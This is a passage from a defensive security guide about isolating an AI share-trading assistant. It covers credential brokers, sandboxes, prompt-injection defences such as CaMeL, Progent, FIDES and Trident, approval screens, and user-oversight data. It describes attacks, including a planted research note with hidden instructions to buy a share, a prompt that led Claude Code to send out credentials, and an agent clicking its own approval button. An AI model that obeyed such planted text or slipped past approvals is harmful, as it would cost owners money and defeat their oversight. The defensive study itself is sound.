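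Anthropic concluded that approving a site grants access to everything the site can do. Its proxy now rejects requests to Anthropic's service that don't carry the session's own token. A list of approved sites can also limit what is allowed on each site. *Sandlock*, for example, can restrict the type of request and the page.

For the share account, the script that calculates returns needs no network access. A separate tool can fetch the news and return the text. The broker's address shouldn't be on the assistant's list of allowed addresses, because only the gateway needs to contact the broker. The gateway should have its own short list, so that a bug can't make it send the key to any other address.

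### How an order gets its key

An agent that can read credentials may leak them. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of Anthropic's 25 runs of the prompt. The instructions came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect.

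The solution is to let the agent use a key without ever having it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe this as granting a narrow action that the agent can't export. The program that holds the key is often called a credential broker, which has nothing to do with stockbrokers. In the share account, the gateway does this job. An order for $1,800 of XMPL would go like this:

1. The assistant sends the gateway the operation, the fund and the amount. It attaches a session token, which identifies the current session and works only at the gateway.
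2. The gateway confirms that the session token is genuine and hasn't expired. It then fills in the rest of the request and runs its checks.
3. If the order passes, the gateway gets a token from the broker that allows trading in this one account and expires within minutes.
4. The gateway attaches that token to the order and sends it to the broker.
5. The broker replies to the gateway, which passes on only the order's status. The assistant never receives the trading token.

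Some brokers offer only a permanent key. The gateway can use one in steps 3 and 4, but a leak would be more serious. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that anyone who has such a key can use it, and the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a thief.

The session token can be made safer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes tokens that expire quickly, cover only the task at hand and work only for the program that received them. A thief who copied one to another computer couldn't use it there.

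Several companies already use parts of this design. Claude Code's web version pushes code to GitHub through a proxy, which checks the session's limited credential and the destination branch before adding the real token. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the sandbox contains only placeholders and a proxy swaps in the real secrets for approved destinations. However, a proxy that checks only the destination is still a thin wrapper.

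A strict broker can be very small. OpenAI's *codex-responses-api-proxy* forwards one type of request to one address, adds the key, and rejects everything else.

A developer also has to decide how much a refusal should reveal. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) recommends using the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't learn the rules by trial and error. That is sensible for a bad token, but when an order is too large, stating the limit is better because it isn't secret and helps an honest assistant.

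### What a hijacked agent can still do

An attacker who gains complete control of the assistant's process can't read the brokerage key or change the limits, but can make any request the gateway permits. Under the limits set earlier, the attacker can make trades of up to $2,000 each in the owner's permitted funds, with turnover capped at $6,000 a day and $20,000 a month. The attacker can also read the holdings, lie to the owner about what the assistant has done, and send the gateway strange requests in search of a bug.

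Short-lived tokens don't prevent this, because the hijacked process can keep using its valid session. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that OAuth can confirm that an agent's token is valid but can't stop hostile text from steering the agent to the wrong target. The owner can end the session, and the gateway should then reject its token immediately.

### IsolateGPT: a separate environment for each app

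An assistant may also use a calendar, a mailbox and several other services. After studying the 2023 plugin store, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner recommended giving each plugin its own sandbox. All three worked with Wu and others to build a system that does this, described in *IsolateGPT* (2024) and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

A central hub receives the user's request and chooses an app. The app runs in its own environment, called a spoke, with its own copy of the language model and its own memory. Spokes can't contact each other directly. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the hub gets the user's approval before passing it on. Ordinary software handles these messages at both ends, so there is no model at that step for a prompt injection to manipulate.

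In one test, a malicious ride-booking app told the model to add $10 to a rival's fares. The attack worked in a version of the system without isolation. In IsolateGPT, the instruction never reached the rival's spoke, and the fares stayed correct.

Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take over other apps or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user approved a permission request, which appeared in 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning. The success rate with isolation would depend on how many users ignored the warning, which the researchers didn't measure. They used GPT-4, so both figures would probably be different with a current model.

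Isolation didn't reduce accuracy on tasks that used apps, but it took longer:

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps sharing data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

About three-quarters of the requests took less than 30% longer. The cost, measured on a tenth of the requests, was 1.85 times as high. Most of the delay came from extra planning by the models, and the researchers hadn't optimised their prototype.

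IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop an attack within a single app. If a fake article misled the trading app, the app couldn't reach the mailbox without the owner's permission, but the article could still lead to a bad order.

### Checking what a tool really does

A separate environment limits the damage a tool can do, but the owner may still not know what the tool does inside it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also sends the file's size to an outside service.

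The Brown University researchers combine two methods. First, a program reads the tool's code without running it and lists every effect the code could have, such as writing a file or using the network. This list can be too cautious. It might show that a tool writes files, but the location is often unknown until somebody calls the tool, so a strict policy would have to reject the tool.

The tool's developer therefore wraps each risky operation in its own tiny sandbox. The user's application sends a specific policy with each call, such as permission to write only in one folder, and the sandbox blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. The code analysis also confirms that the developer has used a sandbox for every risky operation and hasn't tampered with the policy.

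Adam and colleagues compared four kinds of protection in three programming scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one. In one scenario, an agent published a project that might or might not contain a secret key.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
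| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The single sandbox did badly because it applied one fixed policy to every call, so it couldn't block access to the secret key without also blocking harmless projects.

Three scenarios are too few to predict how well this would work elsewhere, and the researchers supplied the correct policies themselves. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript. The code analysis can't follow what happens inside a website or another program that a tool uses, so the prototype relies there on its sandboxes, which can limit a tool to certain sites but not to certain pages or actions on a site. For a tool on somebody else's server, the user would need proof that the server is running the analysed code. The approach is promising, but an owner today will mostly have to rely on ordinary sandboxes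 and choose tools carefully.

### Testing the isolation

A sandbox can be missing or incomplete without anyone noticing. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, administrators must change a setting to make Claude Code treat a missing sandbox as a hard failure. Anthropic's documentation lists an optional extra for Linux that blocks local sockets, which programs use to communicate on the same computer.

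The best test is to try the forbidden actions from inside the sandbox, using a fake key in place of the real one. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, and the Mac version can log what the sandbox denied. For the share account, the owner could try these:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | What should happen | What the logs should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Open a website that isn't on the list | The connection fails | A denial from the proxy, with the site's name |
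| Contact the broker directly | The connection fails | A denial from the proxy or firewall |
| Contact another container or the home router | The connection fails | A denial, if the firewall records them |
| Read the file that holds the fake key | "Permission denied" or "No such file" | A denial from a restricted process, but perhaps nothing from a virtual machine |
| Change the gateway's settings | The write fails | The same as for reading the key |
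| Send an order with an expired session token | The gateway refuses it | A refusal at the gateway, and no order at the broker |
| Request a withdrawal with a valid session token | The gateway refuses it | A refusal that names the forbidden operation |
| Use a stranger's key at an approved site | The proxy rejects it | A denial, even though the site is on the list |

A virtual machine may log nothing when code looks for the key, because the file doesn't exist inside it. The owner should also check that nobody has connected a folder containing credentials, or the control socket for Docker, a program for running containers. OpenAI warns against sharing either with a container.

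A failed connection alone is weak evidence that the sandbox is blocking access, since the website might be down. The owner should run the same test outside the sandbox, where it is expected to succeed, and then make a permitted request from inside. If the permitted request fails too, the network may be broken.

A denied request in the logs can be the first sign of trouble. A single blocked website may be an innocent mistake, but repeated attempts to reach the broker directly are a good reason to stop the assistant. OpenAI's staff review Codex's logs by comparing blocked connections with the user's original request and the agent's other actions.

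The logs are less helpful when data leaves by a permitted route. Anthropic warns that such a leak looks like any other successful, authorised request. The owner might find the leak later only if the proxy recorded what the assistant sent, as well as where.

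## Keeping untrusted text from steering permitted requests

Suppose the owner has added a few individual shares to the permitted list, including one in a small company with the made-up symbol OBSC. The owner tells the assistant to read the day's research on three of those shares and put $1,800 into the most promising one. Someone who already holds OBSC has published a page that looks like a professional research note. It praises the company and contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to buy the share. The assistant reads the note and asks the gateway to buy $1,800 of OBSC.

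The order passes every check. OBSC is on the list, $1,800 is under the $2,000 limit, the price has barely moved, and the assistant hasn't traded that day. One purchase is worth little to the attacker, but if thousands of assistants read the same note, their orders could push the price up long enough for the attacker to sell.

Isolation doesn't help either, because the assistant never left its sandbox or touched the brokerage key. It made the kind of request the gateway is meant to carry out. The 2023 demonstration in which a web page led ChatGPT to fetch a user's email through a plugin also relied on permitted requests.

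The gateway receives an operation, a symbol and an amount. All three would be the same if the owner had picked OBSC, so the gateway can't detect that the symbol came from a stranger's web page. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to track or restrict what such text can influence.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model takes the owner's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. The owner's request would go like this:

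1. The privileged model asks for the day's research. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the most promising share in VAR1. The controller inserts the text and runs the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the answer as VAR2, again without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks to buy $1,800 of VAR2. The controller fills in the symbol and sends the request to the gateway.

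If the note contained an instruction to sell everything, nothing would happen, because only the quarantined model reads the note and that model can't sell anything. But it can still answer "OBSC", so the planted note works.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out this flaw, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can get it to return a different address.

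Willison called the two-model solution "pretty bad" when proposing it. It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Willison allowed the controller to pass on an answer from a fixed set of categories, after checking that the answer is in the set. Later designs use this exception heavily.

### Tracking where each value came from

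Google DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write the whole plan as a short program before any model reads the research. For the owner's request, the program might look like this:

```
notes = get_research()
share = ask_quarantined_model("Which share is most promising?", notes)
buy(share, amount_usd=1800)
```

The software that runs the program records where each value came from. The notes came from the web, so they are untrusted, and so is the share, because it came from the notes. The amount is trusted because it came from the owner. Before the program buys anything, the software checks a policy. If the policy requires the choice of share to come from a trusted source, the software stops the order or asks the owner.

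CaMeL can therefore stop the OBSC purchase, which the two-model pattern can't. It would also stop the purchase of a good share recommended in an honest note, because that share's symbol would come from untrusted text too. The owner could loosen the policy to accept any share on the permitted list, but that would allow the OBSC purchase again.

Fixing the program in advance still helps a lot, because nothing in the note can add a step such as selling the owner's other holdings. The design can also improve privacy. Extracting a symbol from a note is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the owner's computer could do it, and the company that runs the main model would never receive the owner's documents.

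Information can still leak through the pattern of a program's actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a program that contacts a website as many times as the value of a secret number, which reveals the number to anyone who can read the site's logs. If the assistant fetched one page for each share the owner holds, the site's operator could count the shares.

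### Planning before other apps can interfere

The apps that an assistant uses may also be hostile. IsolateGPT runs each app in its own environment, but Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found in *ACE* that IsolateGPT's central models still read the apps' descriptions and outputs. In one of their attacks, a ride-booking app's description made the planner leave out a rival app. In another, an app's output made the system report an inflated fare for the rival.

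Their own design, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, works in three stages:

1. A model reads only the owner's request and writes a plan that uses imaginary apps, such as ResearchReader, SharePicker and OrderPlacer. It doesn't know which apps the owner has installed.
2. The system matches each imaginary app with an installed one. It judges every possible match separately, so one app's description can't affect another app's chances. It prefers combinations that need fewer privileges, and rejects any plan that would send private data to an app without clearance for it.
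3. Each app runs in its own container. Software passes the output to the next app as data of a fixed type and never puts it in a planning model's prompt.

Neither the note nor the news app can add a sale to this plan or remove a step from it. But whichever app fills the SharePicker role has to use the research and can return OBSC. ACE's data-flow check mainly protects secrets, and a share symbol isn't secret.

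Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks hidden in the output of apps, and it blocked all of them. These attacks try to make an agent call an extra tool that the user's task doesn't need, so the result is little evidence of how ACE would handle the OBSC order, which uses a tool that the task does need. With its best pair of models, ACE chose the right app and ran it successfully in 75.2% of cases.

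### Checking each action against rules for the task

Another approach is to let the assistant read the note and restrict what it can do afterwards. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that does this with rules about tool calls:

1. A model reads the owner's request and writes rules for the task. One rule might allow purchases of up to $1,800 if the share is on the owner's list.
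2. Ordinary software checks every tool call and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. As the assistant learns more, a model can propose new rules. Software compares the old and new policies, applies the change immediately if it only removes permissions, and otherwise requires approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P) and an expansion otherwise. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, determines which it is, so a misled model can't disguise an expansion as a narrowing. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of the updates were expansions.

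If the note tells the assistant to sell the owner's funds, the rules block the sale, and adding a rule to permit it requires approval. But the existing rules already allow the assistant to buy OBSC. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker from tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product among valid options, which is what the planted note does.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver would detect the loosening, but someone would still have to refuse it.

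### Labelling information

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data. One label shows whether the data is trusted, and another shows who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.

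With labels alone, reading the research would make everything in the model's context untrusted, and a strict policy would then block every purchase. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model:

1. FIDES fetches the research, labels it untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planning model can still see trusted data, such as the broker's prices.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model to choose between OBSC and the two other shares. Software forces the answer to be one of the three symbols.
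3. The planning model looks at the answer, which carries a label saying that it is untrusted but comes from a short list.
4. The policy determines whether such a limited answer may influence a purchase.

Limiting the answer to three symbols works well against injected instructions, because an attacker can't fit "sell everything" into it. However, the attacker can still get the assistant to choose OBSC. If the policy allows trades based on the answer, the assistant can then buy OBSC, but if the policy blocks them, the assistant can't trade on research at all. FIDES lets the owner choose between these policies deliberately, but there may be no good option.

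Sometimes an agent can manage without the untrusted text. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It identified a large payment using the trusted amounts and dates, without reading the description, which an outsider could have written. This was partly luck, since a large payment isn't necessarily suspicious. But an assistant could reasonably keep the share account balanced using only the broker's prices and holdings.

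### Measuring how much the text can influence

*Trident* (2026), a paper from November, describes a system that divides the work between three models. A planner chooses the actions, a data model reads untrusted text, and a policy model writes the rules. A monitor, which is ordinary software, checks everything they produce. For the owner's request, the steps would be:

1. The policy model reads the request and a set of permanent rules. It writes rules for this task, such as one purchase of up to $1,800 from the three shares. It finishes before any model reads the research, which it never sees.
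2. The planner fetches the research and receives a handle, a name that stands for the hidden text.
3. The planner asks the data model to choose one of the three shares or none. With four possible answers, the reply carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information.
4. The monitor deducts 2 bits from an influence budget and shows the planner the answer.
5. The planner requests the purchase, and the monitor checks it against both sets of rules.

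A second budget limits feedback to the planner, because an action's success or failure can also reveal information. Each report of success or failure uses one bit of this budget if it might depend on hidden information.

*Trident* gives a computer-checked proof that these budgets limit an attacker's influence. Suppose the influence budget is b bits, the feedback budget is f bits, and everything except the hostile text stays the same, including the models' random choices and the user's decisions. Then the attacker's possible texts can lead to at most 2^(b+f) different sequences of visible actions. With 2 bits in each budget, the limit is 16.

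That is a tight limit on an attacker who can write anything. But it restricts the number of possible outcomes, not how harmful they are, and one of the 16 could be the purchase of OBSC. The paper acknowledges that even a single bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it.

Trident does better when the attacker needs to supply a precise value. In the paper's main example, an attacker has added a new bank account number to the invoice in a caterer's email. Trident takes account numbers only from the company's vendor records. The email can influence which of three known vendors gets the money, but it can't introduce a new account.

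### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems have been tested on the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* gives an agent 97 tasks across a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. It pairs each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. The bank has 16 tasks and nine goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four settings together have 629. One of the bank's tasks is to pay a bill described in a file, and one of the goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker.

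The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how many attacks achieve the attacker's goal. Ordinary code checks the results, because the same attack might also manipulate a model acting as judge.

*Trident* compares four of the defences using the same models and a later version of AgentDojo with 909 attacks. The attack figures assume that the user grants every approval request:

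| Defence | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Successful attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 56.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Progent | 4.6% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| FIDES | 0.1% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 3.1% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 83.9% |
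| Trident | 0.1% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 82.4% |

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL and FIDES stopped nearly every attack, but the agent then completed fewer than half of its tasks. The agent completed more tasks with Progent or Trident than with no defence, because the attacks had been disrupting its work.

No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 even without a defence, so its results can't be used to judge the defences. They don't show that the model is safe either. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence that stops one particular attack is easy to build, and that a proper test needs attacks tailored to the defence.

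The developers' own results aren't comparable with this table or with each other:

| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Why the figures differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many as without it | The researchers approved every expansion of the rules |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | None, after a manual check | 41% to 59%, depending on the setting, without an attack | The researchers used a different attack and discounted cases that the benchmark had misjudged |

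FIDES also had an advantage in its developers' test, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real owner couldn't know in advance which fields an attack would use. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks, but the paper they cite for this has a title about a different subject, so the figure needs a better source. Trident's developers ran the comparison in which their system did well, and they wrote its permanent rules specifically for the benchmarks.

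### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, meaning the right next step depends on what the agent reads. The owner's request is also data-dependent.

Trident's developers therefore built another benchmark, ReplanInject. It has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them the text that contains the attack also determines part of the plan. *Trident* reports these results, again with every approval request granted:

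| Defence | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Successful attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 20.2% | 12.9% | 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Progent | 33.1% | 35.4% | 7.0% | 55.7% |
| FIDES | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| FIDES with approvals | 6.5% | 36.6% | 6.0% | 75.2% |
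| Trident | 4.1% | 54.2% | 3.4% | 64.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but with GPT-4.1 it completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted text. If an owner used CaMeL with a strict policy for the share account, the policy would block the assistant's call for the same reason every time the assistant found a good share.

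FIDES with approvals completed the most tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of those runs. After that, the user's approval was the only check left. Trident enforces its permanent rules even on actions the user approves.

Trident did worst on the 18 tasks in which the text determines which actions to take, completing 22% to 41% of the attacked runs, depending on the model. Its developers examined 48 failed runs, and only one failed because the planner needed text that was hidden from it. Most of the others failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong record, so a more capable model would probably complete more of them.

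An attack designed against Trident succeeded in 10.0% of runs with GPT-4.1 when the user granted every request. It would have failed if the user had rejected each request that showed the attacker's action, but real users won't always notice that action. Trident also costs more to run, at $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject task. That is a small price for checking an $1,800 order, but it would add up for an agent handling thousands of minor requests.

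### The work of writing policies and labels

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and what untrusted data may influence. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers list the burden of writing and maintaining policies among its limitations. He has worked on application security for two decades and is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

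A model can write some of the rules. Progent's automatically written rules cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% before any updates. Trident replaced its hand-written permanent rules with generic ones that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. On ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, the share of attacked tasks completed fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8%.

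This suggests that an owner can start with generic rules and concentrate on the few actions that move money. For the share account, the most important rule specifies which sources may supply the symbol in a purchase.

The gateway can't rely on the model to report where the symbol came from, so other software has to track it from the moment the research arrives. That software becomes part of the trusted code. It has to handle every document the assistant reads, so it will probably be larger than the gateway and harder to review.

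### A false note with no instructions

Suppose the attacker replaces the hidden line with a false claim that OBSC has won a huge contract. The note no longer contains an instruction for a defence to block. The quarantined model can work exactly as intended and still choose OBSC, because the research makes OBSC look like the best share.

*Trident* states that its system doesn't judge whether content is true, so a false answer reaches the planner if it has the right form. The attacker may not need to lie, since a note could accurately describe OBSC's rising sales but leave out its debts.

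Human investors face the same problem. Tracking the origin of data can't solve it, but can limit the loss. The owner could choose the share and let only the decision to buy it depend on the research. A fake note could then trigger a purchase but couldn't affect which share was bought.

Removing small companies from the permitted list would also help, because a planted note is unlikely to move the price of a large fund enough for the attacker to profit. An owner who wants to keep small companies on the list could set a much lower limit for purchases where untrusted text supplied the symbol. If that limit were $200 a month, the planted note could cost the owner at most $200 that month instead of $1,800.

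## Getting a person's approval, for one action or in advance

If a web page persuades the assistant to buy $1,800 of OBSC, the gateway can't tell whether the purchase is wise, but it can ask the owner before placing the order. The owner has three options:

- approve every order individually
- approve only orders above a threshold, such as $1,000
- approve a set of conditions in advance, such as "buy up to $300 of XMPL each month", and let the gateway place any order that meets them

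An owner can combine these methods. In the share account, the gateway could place orders of up to $1,000 by itself, ask about orders between $1,000 and $2,000, and refuse anything larger. The owner never sees a request over the hard limit, so a tired owner can't approve it by mistake.

Like the daily limit, the threshold should apply to a running total, so the assistant can't avoid it by splitting a purchase. The gateway could also require approval for any purchase, even a $50 one, if the symbol came from untrusted text.

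### What the approval screen should show

The screen should show exactly what the gateway will do if the owner approves. For the $1,800 purchase of XMPL, it might contain these lines:

| Line on the screen | What it helps the owner notice |
|---|---|
| Buy about 40 shares of XMPL for $1,800 | A mix-up between dollars and shares |
| $45.00 a share at 10:31:07 | An old or wrong price |
| Cash left afterwards: $4,200 | An order too large for the account |
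| You already own 60 shares of XMPL | A purchase the assistant has made before |
| Purchases today, including this one: $1,800 of $5,000 | A large purchase split into small ones |
| A web page influenced the choice of XMPL | A planted recommendation |
| Expires at 10:36:07 | A request that has waited too long |

The gateway should write these lines from the request it is about to send. If the model wrote them, a planted note could get it to describe OBSC as a large, safe fund, or to show $180 instead of $1,800. Similarly, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for shopping agents, requires the buyer to consent on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.

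The owner may still want to know why the assistant chose XMPL. The gateway can show the model's explanation below the facts, clearly labelled, but a persuasive explanation could lead the owner to approve a bad order. Anthropic had this concern about auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it also saw the commentary and the results of tool calls.

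The owner also needs to approve the order somewhere the assistant can't reach, such as a phone app that asks for a fingerprint. If the approval button is on a web page and the assistant controls the browser, the assistant can click it.

### Tying an approval to one order

An approval should cover one exact order, expire soon and work only once. The gateway can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a different code.

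1. The gateway fills in the whole request and calculates its hash.
2. It shows the owner a screen generated from the same request.
3. When the owner approves, the gateway stores the approval with the hash and an expiry time.
4. Just before sending the order, the gateway calculates the hash again. It also checks that the approval is unused and hasn't expired, and repeats the hard blocks.
5. It marks the approval as used and sends the order under its idempotency key.

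If a bug changes 40 shares to 400 after the owner approves, the hashes won't match and the gateway will refuse the order. The approval expires because an owner who agreed to buy at $45.00 this morning hasn't agreed to tomorrow's price. Five minutes may be too short for someone in a meeting, but the assistant can make a new request with a new price.

The gateway marks the approval as used before it sends the order. If it did this afterwards, two copies of the gateway running at once could each find the approval unused and place the order. If the gateway crashes between the two actions, it can safely resend the order under the same key.

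Software that has to interpret an approval can apply it to actions the person didn't approve. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode's reviewer had allowed. In most cases, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Comparing two hashes avoids this problem because it requires no interpretation.

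### How a Citigroup trader confirmed a $196 billion mistake

A good approval screen can still fail if the person doesn't read it. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the firm's risk. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later described what went wrong.

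According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader could enter the size of the sale in one of two fields, either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a $444 billion sale of shares in 349 companies.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the value of the sale. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 in place of the real one and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

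At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft blocks. One soft block covered any sale worth more than $100 million in total, but because of the missing data, its warning said only that the system couldn't find the total. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

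The hard blocks removed the largest individual orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last pop-up, titled "Final Trade Confirmation", which correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

Most of the sale never reached the market, thanks to automatic controls:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the sale | 349 | $444 billion |
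| Hard blocks in the order system stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after they began trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system sold the shares gradually, which gave the trader time to notice. At 9:07, a separate risk system showed a large and growing negative position where the trader expected a positive one. The trader cancelled the sale at 9:10, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

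People whose job was to watch for such problems didn't stop it. The team that normally monitored these orders was away, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts. Another team emailed about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

The London desk had hard blocks on each company's shares but none on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since 2013, and the FCA found that one in London would have cancelled the entire sale. The limit didn't need to be precise. New York's was $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell, but the mistaken sale was 111 times that limit.

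Asking a person to confirm an order therefore doesn't replace a hard block. The risk is probably greater with an agent, because the person approving the order didn't write it and may have no number in mind. The owner of the share account should keep the hard limits on each order and on the daily total, even if they plan to read each request carefully. If the gateway can't get a price, it should refuse the order rather than display a placeholder. It should also show each order on its own screen, with the total value at the top.

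### How carefully people check agents' requests

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than a trading assistant would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests; an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

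Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.

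The experiment also suggests that adding a person to an automatic check may achieve little if the person sees every request. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

These results support the case for a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. Commands are also harder to read than an order like "Buy about 40 shares of XMPL for $1,800", so an owner with a good approval screen would probably catch more than 13.6% of bad orders. The decline over a long session is more worrying, because repetition could have the same effect on someone approving trades.

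People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of those users may prefer another approach rather than see a danger. Still, the difference suggests that an owner might give more thought to a monthly investment plan than to each purchase in it.

Too many requests can also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

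The two main ways to reduce the number of approval requests are sandboxes and hard limits. A sandbox removed most of Claude Code's requests, but it doesn't work for share orders, which always have an effect outside it. Hard limits can make small orders safe enough to place without asking.

The other way is automatic review, as in auto mode. An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An owner might reasonably review large trades too.

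### Forty requests a day, or four

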